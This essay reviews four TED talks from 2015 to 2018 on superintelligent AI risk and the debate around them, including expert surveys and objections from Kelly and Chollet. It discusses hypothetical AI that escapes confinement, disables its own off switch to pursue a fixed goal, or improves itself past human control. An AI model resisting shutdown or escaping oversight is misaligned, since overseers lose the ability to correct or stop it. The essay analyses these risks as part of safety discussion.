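# Four TED talks on the risk of superintelligent AI, 2015 to 2018

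## The four talks and where their argument came from

Between 2015 and 2018, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark each gave a TED talk on the risk that people might build machines they cannot control. All four talks were about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. All four speakers thought a machine could do great harm without any malice if it was very good at reaching its goals and those goals differed from people's. They agreed much less about the remedy, and Harris told his audience that he did not have one.

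### TED and the speakers

TED, which stands for technology, entertainment and design, is a nonprofit organisation that holds conferences and publishes many of the talks as free videos. Richard Saul Wurman, who had noticed those three fields converging, staged the first conference with Harry Marks in 1984. It lost money, and they didn't hold another until 1990, but the conference has been annual since then. In 2001 the foundation of the media entrepreneur Chris Anderson bought TED, and Anderson became its curator. He questions Russell on stage at the end of the 2017 talk. The first videos went online on 27 June 2006.

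Main-stage speakers get about 18 minutes, according to TED's *Programs & initiatives*, and all four talks are within that limit. TED's *Conferences* describes an event of 50 or more talks over three days to a week. A curatorial team picks the speakers, and attendees apply and pay a fee. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark spoke at the flagship conference, which TED holds each year on the west coast of North America. Harris spoke at TEDSummit, a five-day gathering in Banff, Canada, for the most active members of TED's community.

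Bostrom gave the first talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, in March 2015. Since 2005 he had led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a group of mathematicians, philosophers and scientists who studied humanity's long-term prospects, and he had published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The talk lasts 16 minutes 31 seconds in the version on the subtitling site Amara.

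Harris's *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* followed in June 2016 and lasts 14 minutes 27 seconds. Harris has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, but most people knew him for his podcast and for bestsellers such as *The End of Faith*. He had the least professional connection with AI of the four speakers.

Russell's *3 principles for creating safer AI* dates from April 2017. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities use it, according to TED's profile of him. The video lasts 17 minutes 35 seconds, including about two minutes of questions from Anderson.

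Tegmark's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (April 2018) lasts 17 minutes 15 seconds. Tegmark teaches at MIT and has written on subjects from cosmology to AI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a small nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of technology. His talk opens with terms taken from the title of *Life 3.0*, a book he had recently published.

The talks appeared on YouTube somewhat after they were given. The episode database TheTVDB dates Bostrom's video to 27 April 2015, Harris's to 29 September 2016, Russell's to 15 May 2017 and Tegmark's to 13 June 2018.

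| Speaker | Event | Title | Main comparison | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | TED2015, March 2015 | *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* | Chimpanzees; King Midas | Work out in advance how to build a machine that learns and shares human values |
| Sam Harris | TEDSummit, June 2016 | *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* | Ants | No solution; a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests |
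| Stuart Russell | TED2017, April 2017 | *3 principles for creating safer AI* | Gorillas; King Midas | Machines that serve human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn them from human choices |
| Max Tegmark | TED2018, April 2018 | *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* | A rocket; the West African black rhino | Safety engineering before the technology arrives, including research on aligning its goals with human ones |

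### The terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that matches people across nearly all tasks or jobs. Bostrom meant the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. Tegmark meant a machine that matches human intelligence at all tasks, which is stricter because falling short on a single task is enough to fail. Superintelligence lies beyond both, and even sympathetic writers have confused the two levels. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), a notice for Tegmark's own institute, reported that Bostrom's polls of researchers put superintelligence at 2040 or 2050, but Bostrom had given those years for an even chance of human-level machines.

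An intelligence explosion is one route from the first level to the second. If machines become better than people at AI research, they can design better machines, which can then do the same. This process might run much faster than human research and leave human ability far behind. Harris spoke of this as a risk, Bostrom thought it might happen, and Tegmark called the possibility controversial. Russell never mentioned it. His argument requires only that machines make better decisions than people do, however slowly they get there, so refuting the intelligence explosion would not refute his argument.

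Bostrom used the phrase "control problem" for the problem of making sure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they want. Russell and Tegmark spoke of value alignment, which means making a machine's objective match what people actually want. The two are close, but the control problem is broader, because people could also try to control a machine with the wrong goals by confining it or staying ready to switch it off. Bostrom discussed such measures at length before he gave up on them.

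The speakers also defined intelligence. For Tegmark it is the ability to accomplish complex goals, and for Harris it is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Bostrom asked his audience to think of it as an optimisation process that steers the future towards a particular set of outcomes. None of these definitions requires consciousness, and Harris said outright that his worry holds whether or not the machines are conscious. The objection that machines do not really think therefore has little force against the speakers' claims, which concern what machines can bring about. Defining the word this way has a drawback, though. When Bostrom said that high intelligence has no necessary connection with worthwhile goals, he added the words "in this sense". A listener who believes that real intelligence includes good judgement about goals has so far been given a definition but no argument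 for accepting it.

### What each speaker argued

Bostrom, in the transcript on Amara, began by saying that if the Earth had formed a year ago, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. He attributed this recent burst of change to the brain. The ape Kanzi, who mastered 200 word-symbols, and the physicist Ed Witten have brains of much the same construction, and evolution had only about 250,000 generations in which to make them differ. Fairly minor changes therefore took us from broken branches to ballistic missiles, and a further change in whatever does the thinking could have enormous consequences. Machines might supply that change, because a transistor switches billions of times a second while a neuron fires perhaps 200 times, and a computer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull. He expected AI to climb slowly to the level of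 a "village idiot" and then pass Witten almost at once, after which humanity's fate would depend on the machine much as the chimpanzees' fate now depends on people. He warned against imagining such a machine as a person, and used the story of King Midas to show the danger of giving a powerful process a badly specified goal. People might switch the machine off or confine it to a secure computer with no network connection, but he doubted that either would work forever against a cleverer adversary, so the machine has to be safe even after it escapes. He proposed building a machine that uses its own intelligence to learn what people value. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve the problem, and wanted them to solve as much of it as possible before anyone learned to build superintelligence.

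Harris started with his listeners' feelings. He predicted that they would find his subject fun, as nobody would find a coming famine fun, and he counted that reaction as part of the danger. He then offered them two doors. Behind the first, computers stop improving for good, which he thought only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a global pandemic could bring about. Behind the second, they keep improving until they surpass people and begin to improve themselves. He expected no malice from such machines, only the disregard that builders show for ants on a building site. Anyone who doubted that superintelligence would come, he said, had to reject one of three assumptions:

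1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings do not stand anywhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

He added that speed alone would be enough. A machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but running a million times faster, would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. Even if the machine had no safety flaws, Harris foresaw extreme inequality, mass unemployment and a dangerous race between states, because being six months ahead would amount to a lead of 500,000 years. Finally, he disputed two reassurances. The first was that all this is far off, and he replied that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to do it safely. The second was that machines will share our values because we will merge with them, and he replied that building the machine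 alone looks easier than joining it to a brain, and that in a race the easier thing gets done first.

If Harris's three assumptions hold, they lead to a machine far beyond human ability, but they do not determine what it would do. For that, he relied on his ant analogy and his claim that the slightest divergence of goals could destroy us. He said little about why goals would diverge or why a small divergence would be fatal. Bostrom had spent the middle of his talk on these questions, and Russell spent most of his on them.

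Russell opened with Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest Go players, losing to a computer. He predicted that soon after machines learned to read with understanding, they would have read everything people ever wrote. With this knowledge and their ability to look further ahead, they would make better decisions than people in the real world. He said the benefits could be unlimited, but he also described an old worry, which he called "the gorilla problem" because gorillas' ancestors gave rise to a smarter species, humans. He rejected stopping AI research, partly because of the benefits and partly, he admitted, because he is an AI researcher. He saw two ways things could go wrong. People may state an objective that is not what they want, as Midas did. A machine with a fixed objective, even one as simple as fetching coffee, also has a reason to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch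 the coffee if somebody has turned it off. He proposed redefining AI so that a machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, which it would not know at the outset and would learn about by observing human choices. Because it is uncertain about those preferences, such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. He said that he and his colleagues could prove, for a simple case, that people are better off with such a machine than without it.

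Russell then went through the difficulties. People behave badly, make mistakes and want different things, so a machine that served everybody would have to weigh one person's preferences against another's. His example was a household robot that abandons its hungry owner to help people in South Sudan who need it more. He was still hopeful, because human writing contains a huge record of people doing things and others getting upset about it, and because companies have money at stake. He said a single robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would finish the industry. Anderson asked whether one hard-wired rule, to obey anyone who reaches for the switch, would be enough. Russell said that would be a terrible idea, and gave the example of a five-year-old riding alone in a self-driving car. Russell was the only one of the four speakers to describe a mechanism in any detail, so his proposal is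 the easiest to test.

Tegmark's talk had the broadest scope and the most cheerful tone of the four. In the Amara transcript, he starts 13.8 billion years ago and sorts life into three kinds. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, cannot learn during its lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0 and can learn new skills, which he likened to installing software. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could also redesign its own hardware. He borrowed a rocket metaphor from his friend Jaan Tallinn to divide the talk into power, steering and destination. For power, he described a landscape in which height stands for the difficulty of a task and a rising sea stands for what AI can do. AGI arrives when the water covers everything. On steering, he said that people learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes, but called this a lousy strategy for nuclear weapons or AGI, where the first mistake might be the last. He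 preferred NASA's method before Apollo 11 of thinking through everything that could go wrong. He also presented three of the 23 principles from a 2017 conference he helped organise at Asilomar, California: avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, reduce the inequality that AI may cause, and invest much more in safety research. He used the black rhino, which people drove to extinction without hating it, as an example of harm without malice. For destination, he asked what sort of future people want. They could keep a superintelligence under human control like "an enslaved god", though its owners might abuse the power or lose control of it. Some of his colleagues would accept human extinction if the machines were worthy heirs, but he asked how anyone could know that they were. He favoured a third future, in which machines are free and treat people well because their values match ours.

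### Turing, Wiener, Good and *Superintelligence*

These ideas were not new in 2015, as Russell pointed out. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species should "feel greatly humbled". Russell read that sentence aloud, partly because he wanted to come back to the off switch later. The passage is about humiliation, whereas the TED speakers talked about survival. Turing gave a second talk on the subject at about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester.

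Russell's other predecessor was the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Harris named a third, the mathematician I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Bostrom used a version of that line in his talk without mentioning Good, and TED's profile of Bostrom credits the idea to his book. The TED versions leave out Good's condition, which sums up the control problem: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

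The 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these strands together, and Bostrom's talk is largely a condensed version of it. The later speakers drew on a few shared ideas and on one another. Harris borrowed Russell's image of an alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in 50 years. Tegmark borrowed the term "friendly AI" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had worked on the problem for years. Tegmark's institute publicised Bostrom's talk, and it publicised Harris's in *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016). CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, announced the talk by Bostrom, who was one of its advisers. The four speakers had different professional backgrounds and reached similar conclusions, but they had read and quoted each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be.

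### The public mood, 2014 to 2018

Famous people outside the field were already warning about AI when the talks were given. Russell mentioned the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking as people his audience would connect with the idea that AI might end the human race. Gates, speaking in China, said he could not understand people who saw no problem, according to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker. In 2017 Musk and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed a letter asking the United Nations to limit autonomous weapons. Science Friday, an American radio programme, opened an interview with Tegmark about *Life 3.0* with that news.

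Many people who worked on AI disagreed. The New Yorker reported that prominent researchers thought Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, and pointed out that the AI systems of 2015 could barely get a robot to open a door. Tegmark said in 2018 that people still told him to keep quiet because he sounded like a scaremongering Luddite. The public may have been less frightened than either group supposed. Tegmark described a poll, without saying who had answered it, in which most respondents wanted people to build superintelligence but disagreed completely about what would be left for humans to do.

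AI advanced between the first talk and the last. In 2015 Bostrom's examples of general learning were translation between languages and Atari video games, and he said that AI was still nowhere near a human's ability to learn and plan across different domains. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Harris spoke three months later, and Russell used the match to show that AI was progressing faster than people had expected. By April 2018 Tegmark could talk about robots that did backflips, software that generated faces, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which had learned Go by playing against itself, without drawing on 3,000 years of human play.

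## The claim that machines will not stop at human level

Bostrom and Harris argued that machines will not level off once they are as capable as people, and Tegmark thought that they might not. The claim has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that intelligence may be able to go far beyond the human level, and the second is that machines may cross the human range so fast that people barely notice. Harris's argument needed only the first. Bostrom argued for both, and Tegmark left the second open.

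### Bostrom's scale

Bostrom compared the ape Kanzi with the physicist Ed Witten to argue that a small change in a brain can have very large results. He granted that Witten's brain is a little larger and may have a few extra tricks in its wiring. He also showed a graph of world GDP over the past 10,000 years and traced its recent spike to those few changes.

But people had roughly the same brains throughout those 10,000 years and were poor for nearly all of them. A human brain was necessary for ballistic missiles but not sufficient, and Witten also had several centuries of written physics to learn from. Bostrom allowed for this when he called technology the proximate cause of modern productivity and the brain the ultimate one. Still, a listener could accept everything he said about Kanzi and conclude only that a better brain produces benefits after many generations have used it.

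Bostrom's argument from physics is about hardware. At the rates he gave, a transistor running at one gigahertz switches five million times for each time a neuron fires. Signals in a nerve fibre travel at 100 metres per second at most, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light, which is about three million times faster. He compared this potential to the energy in the atom, which was always there but which nobody released until 1945. The figures are good evidence that brains are not the best possible hardware for thinking, but not that anyone knows what to run on the better hardware. Bostrom acknowledged that the cortex still has algorithmic tricks that people don't know how to reproduce.

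Bostrom then drew a scale of intelligence. Most people, he said, put the village idiot at one end and the physicist Edward Witten at the other. On his own scale, AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to match a mouse, which can find its way through cluttered surroundings. Matching a chimpanzee takes many more years, as does matching the village idiot, but AI passes Witten moments later. Bostrom compared AI to a train that will probably rush straight through "Humanville Station".

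The picture was older than the talk. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and summarises the reasoning behind it. On measures such as evolutionary work, number of neurons or brain structure, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is huge and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial. The post also lists performance on various tasks as a measure, but the claim is much weaker there. In proving theorems, for example, the mouse and the chimpanzee both score zero and Einstein is far ahead of most people. How long AI research takes to get from one point to the next depends on which measure tracks the difficulty of the research, and a diagram can't show which one does.

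### Harris's assumptions and his arithmetic

Harris claimed more certainty than Bostrom. He considered the idea that intelligence is information processing in physical systems slightly more than an assumption, because machines already beat people at narrow tasks and because the brain, which can think flexibly about almost anything, is made of atoms. He expected people to keep improving their machines because they want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, understand economies and improve climate science. To show how much room there is above us, he put a chicken, "you and me" and the mathematician John von Neumann on a line and said the line very likely extends much further than we imagine. He called this third assumption the crucial insight but gave it less support than the other two.

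Harris also said that the rate of progress doesn't matter, since any progress will get us there. This isn't quite right, because a machine could improve every year forever and still never pass a fixed level if each improvement were half the size of the one before. A half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one. Brains prove that matter can reach human-level intelligence, so no law of nature sets the limit below that. Harris relied entirely on his third assumption to rule out a limit just above it.

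Harris argued that speed alone would be enough because circuits work about a million times faster than the biochemistry of a brain. One week of running would then equal a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounded up to 20,000. By the same calculation, six months would equal 500,000 years.

The multiplication is correct, but the factor of a million is doubtful. The speed of a machine's components doesn't determine how fast it thinks, because it may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. The chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Kasparov examined a tiny fraction of that number but still won one game and drew three.

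The arithmetic also leaves out everything a researcher does besides thinking. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) called this mistake "thinkism". He argued that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and living cells metabolise at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, so someone still has to check their results against reality. Kelly accepted that AI would speed science up a good deal, but not that the results would arrive in the first hour, day or year.

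Yudkowsky, who believes in rapid gains, has estimated how much slow computers could limit them. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for their computers, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, makes it possible to apply that guess to Harris's case. If a share *w* of the work is waiting and the rest gets *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

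1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

If a tenth of the work is waiting, even infinitely fast thinking makes the job only ten times faster. Yudkowsky's guess corresponds to a waiting share of about 2 per cent. With that share, thinking a million times faster, as Harris supposes, would speed up research about 53 times. A week would then produce about a year of research, not 20,000 years, and a six-month lead would equal about 26 years. The formula is crude, since researchers who think faster would redesign their experiments to wait less. Yudkowsky's case also excluded new experiments in physics and biology, where the waiting share must be far larger. A lead of 26 years would still be alarming in a contest between states, so Harris's worry about a race holds even with the smaller figures.

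### Tegmark's rising sea

In the transcript on Amara, Tegmark describes tasks as a landscape in which rising water represents AI's growing abilities, rather than as a line from a mouse to a genius. The water reaches some places long before others, and he advised his audience to avoid careers at the waterfront. If it covers everything, he said, machines will do most of the further work on AI. Progress might then be much faster than human research and development, which usually takes years.

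The picture comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Tegmark didn't mention on stage. Moravec's passage, written in the late 1990s, appears in *AI: The Great Flood*. He put arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The flood had displaced human calculators half a century earlier and was then reaching the foothills. Moravec thought it would cover the peaks within another half century, and he cheerfully proposed that people build arks and live at sea.

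Moravec's heights are the reverse of what most people would guess, since walking is easy for us and chess is hard. *Moravec's paradox*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, discusses an evolutionary explanation. Perception and movement mattered greatly for survival, and natural selection has worked on them for a very long time, so engineers have a highly refined design to match. The explanation assumes that evolution keeps finding improvements when it has more time, and Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence for this decisive.

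If this argument is right, it partly supports Bostrom. Abstract reasoning is recent, so evolution has probably not refined it much, and machines might pass the best human reasoners without great trouble. But the argument also implies that his line from the mouse to Witten has the order wrong for machines. Deep Blue won its match long before any robot could get around a cluttered house as well as a mouse does. Because a machine can be far past Witten at one thing and behind the mouse at another, there may never be a single moment at which it reaches human level.

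Tegmark said that people who say there will always be jobs humans do better are simply saying that we'll never get AGI. That is true by his definition of AGI, but people may keep jobs that machines do better. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives three reasons. People may keep a comparative advantage, because even if machines are better at every task, it can pay to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the other tasks to people. Customers may prefer that a person does the job. And some decisions may seem to need a human's moral judgement. Tegmark allowed for part of this when he said that we might choose to keep some human jobs.

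### How long machines took to cross the human range

Bostrom's scale implies a long climb to the level of a weak human performer and then a very short step to the level of the best. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared this with the history of particular tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the highest-rated human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses a range from 30 kyu, a beginner's grade, to the top professional grades. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the gap between an untrained and a trained person at naming the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. The project's summary page adds the video game StarCraft.

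| Task | Years to reach the bottom of the human range | Years to cross it | Years from there to the best result of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | About 11 |
| Go | 0 to 19 | More than 30 | 3 |
| Recognising images | More than 14 | 3 | 5 |
| StarCraft | Not given | About 20, from beginner to high professional | Not given |

Only image recognition resembles Bostrom's picture. Chess followed the opposite pattern. Computers played at a beginner's level almost as soon as they could play, then stayed within the human range for half a century. This record suggests that the gap between the village idiot and Witten is not small.

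The table is limited evidence. Mice don't play chess, so the chess scale starts with people and has no lower range for machines to climb slowly. People built each program by hand for one game, often while waiting for faster computers, so the 49 years partly reflect how quickly hardware improved and how many people were interested. The dates can also be uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began as an attempt to answer the same question, points out that researchers have tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person.

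The field took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which went from nothing to a level far above any human in three days of playing against itself. That speed depended on what researchers had learned over the 30 years, so the three days can't replace the longer figure as a forecast for the whole field. They do show how fast a single system can improve once people have found the right method, and Bostrom's train metaphor is closer to that case.

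Results in mathematics since 2025 fit Bostrom's picture better than chess does. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43, and then the last problem that had defeated every AI. The two percentages come from different versions of the set, but a few faulty problems can't explain so large a rise. The set has no beginner's level, so it doesn't measure the whole human range. It also tests solving problems that somebody else has chosen, which is only part of what Witten does.

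### Kelly's objections

Kelly's main objection is to placing intelligence on a single line. He pointed to the graph in Bostrom's book, which shows intelligence rising from a small animal to a genius as if it were loudness measured in decibels. Kelly wrote that there is no scientific basis for ranking animals as different as parrots, octopuses and blue whales by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, he called the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expected AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, none of them above us on a single scale.

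*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts that there may be many abilities but argues that one mind can still be more intelligent than another by being better at all of them. For example, every major-league centre fielder is much better at the job than the blogger because he is better at running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. A reader objected below the post that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. That makes it harder to tell when a machine has surpassed people at everything, but a machine could still do so. The post also predicts that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, one ability after another. This fits Tegmark's image of a rising sea much better than the image of a train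 rushing through the station.

Kelly also held that a general-purpose mind must lose to specialists, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. He argued that machines as a class outdo people physically, but no single machine can run, lift and cut better than an average person. That may be true, but a superintelligence has to outperform people, not specialised machines. Yudkowsky wrote in his MIRI reply that it matters little whether the work is done by one agent or a hundred, if the hundred pursue goals coherently together. A large enough collection of such specialists would raise all of Bostrom's concerns.

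Kelly argued that intelligence is probably finite, as temperature, space and speed are, and asked why the limit couldn't be human intelligence or something slightly better. This directly challenges Harris's third assumption, and Harris had no measurement to answer it with. The best reply uses Bostrom's figures about neurons and skulls. Human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on very little power, so it would be a strange coincidence if their design were also the best that physics allows. Yudkowsky added that a limit is reassuring only if it is low, since even a supernova has a finite temperature.

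Kelly's last complaint was that he could find no evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. The AI experts he asked told him that they had no way to measure it and that it wasn't working that way. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a believer in exponential progress, wrote back to him that each new level takes exponentially more effort, so the levels themselves rise in a straight line. Kelly was right to ask in 2017, but there is now at least one measure of the kind he wanted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. That is exponential growth in performance, but it is measured by the length of tasks, mostly in software, and not by intelligence in general.

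### Chollet and the argument over self-improvement

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky quoted most of its argument in a point-by-point reply. Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

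The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a short and irritated response, called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explained why, with a coin of unknown bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails this comes to 151/227, or about two-thirds. A rival rule might always predict heads with probability 0.73. If the coin has that bias, the rival starts ahead, but Laplace's rule catches up within a couple of hundred tosses. If the true probability is 0.07, the rival keeps predicting badly, while Laplace's rule is soon nearly right. A person is more general still. If heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, a person will notice, while Laplace's rule only settles on a probability of one-third. None of these methods wins on average over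 every conceivable sequence, because almost all conceivable sequences have no pattern. But the actual world is full of patterns, so some methods work on far more of its problems than others. I think this answers the objection based on the theorem, and nothing else in Chollet's case depends on it.

Chollet's more serious argument is that intelligence doesn't reside in single brains. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with one language of fewer than 5,000 words and no writing, and could not have achieved much. People with very high IQs today don't take over the world. He attributed human achievements to civilisation, with its books, computers and billions of people, and thought that only civilisation would ever build an AI more intelligent than a person. He thought a single AI could not design its own successor, just as a single human could not. Bostrom left out this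 contribution of civilisation when he went from Kanzi to missiles.

Yudkowsky replied that the differences among people are a poor guide to what is possible. All humans share one design, and Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's. The fact that no chimpanzee has built a rocket doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. Civilisation doesn't always beat the individual either. Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky argued that people combine their brains badly because they can exchange ideas only through slow speech, and that a machine wouldn't have that handicap.

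The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, took a position between them. He agreed that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone great influence, and cited the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought that a simulated population of even average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Chollet thought that modern science advances at a steady rate, with no more progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the half century before. Barak thought that it accelerates, because scientists use each discovery to make better tools. Yudkowsky broadly sided with Chollet on recent science and blamed bureaucracies for the slowness. None of them offered a measurement of scientific progress, so this part of the dispute rests on impressions.

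Go is also a poor model for AI research in that its rules are complete, so a program can play millions of games inside a computer and immediately learn who won each one. A researcher has to pay for experiments and decide which questions are worth asking. Kirgis and colleagues tested this difference in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

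If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, overall progress should be accelerating. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capabilities, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's September 2026 figures show that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign so far of the runaway growth that an intelligence explosion would produce.

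## The expert surveys behind the predicted dates

Bostrom and Tegmark both cited expert surveys on when human-level machines might arrive. Bostrom said he had asked some of the world's leading AI experts by what year they saw a 50 per cent chance of such machines. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group of experts. He added that they could arrive much later or sooner, and that nobody really knows.

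In the Amara transcript, Tegmark contrasts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought AGI was hundreds of years away, with Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, who was trying to build it much sooner. Tegmark then says that, according to recent surveys, most AI researchers share Hassabis's optimism and expect AGI within decades. He repeats the claim at the end of the talk without mentioning Brooks.

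### Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013

Bostrom ran his survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". They were also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30 years, of reaching that level.

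| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
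| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median is 2040 because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at the AGI conferences. They had chosen to attend meetings about building general intelligence, so they were likely to think it achievable. Of the four groups, only the most cited authors clearly fit Bostrom's description of leading experts, and the median of their 29 replies was 2050. Bostrom's wording in the talk, "almost any job", was also a little stricter than the question, which asked about most professions. A machine could do most professions long before it could do almost any job.

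The median does not show how widely the respondents disagreed. The mean answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, because some people chose very distant years. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these figures. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50 per cent, and 28, about one in six, said it would never reach 90 per cent.

People who thought the subject was confused may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Their answers gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three are too few to be sure.

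Müller and Bostrom also knew that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, and the overall median in their own survey was about 27 years ahead. In an earlier poll, at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 per cent of 123 participants thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. The 2006 poll used a harder test and had a different audience, so the two polls show how much a result can depend on the question and the respondents, not that experts changed their minds between 2006 and 2012.

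Bostrom didn't tell his audience how soon the respondents expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human within two years of reaching human level. That estimate would have given listeners who trusted the experts' dates a reason to doubt his claim that AI would rush past human level, like a train through "Humanville Station".

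### The 2016 survey and "within decades"

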